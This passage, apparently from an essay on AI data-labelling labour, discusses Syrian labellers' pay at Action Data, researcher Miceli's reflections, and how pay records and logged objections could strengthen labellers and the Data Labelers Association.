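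After the workshops, the researchers helped the labellers discuss these problems with Action Data's managers, but don't report any change in pay. Miceli later wrote that the Inquiry couldn't fundamentally change most data workers' conditions either: "All we could offer was solidarity, and that felt thin."

Pay records might be more useful to an organisation such as the Data Labelers Association than to a lone worker with a single record and nothing to compare it with. If several firms published what they paid for similar work, the association could show which of them paid least and pressure their clients.

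A record is most useful when people disagree about what happened. The Syrian labellers and their managers both knew how the firm divided the money, so writing it down would have settled nothing. But in the invented company, nobody knows whether the manager saw the labellers' messages about the slur. If the outsourcing firm had logged when it passed them on, the manager could not claim that nobody had objected. The labellers would be in an even stronger position if the contract required the company to answer their objections before accepting the next batch of labels.
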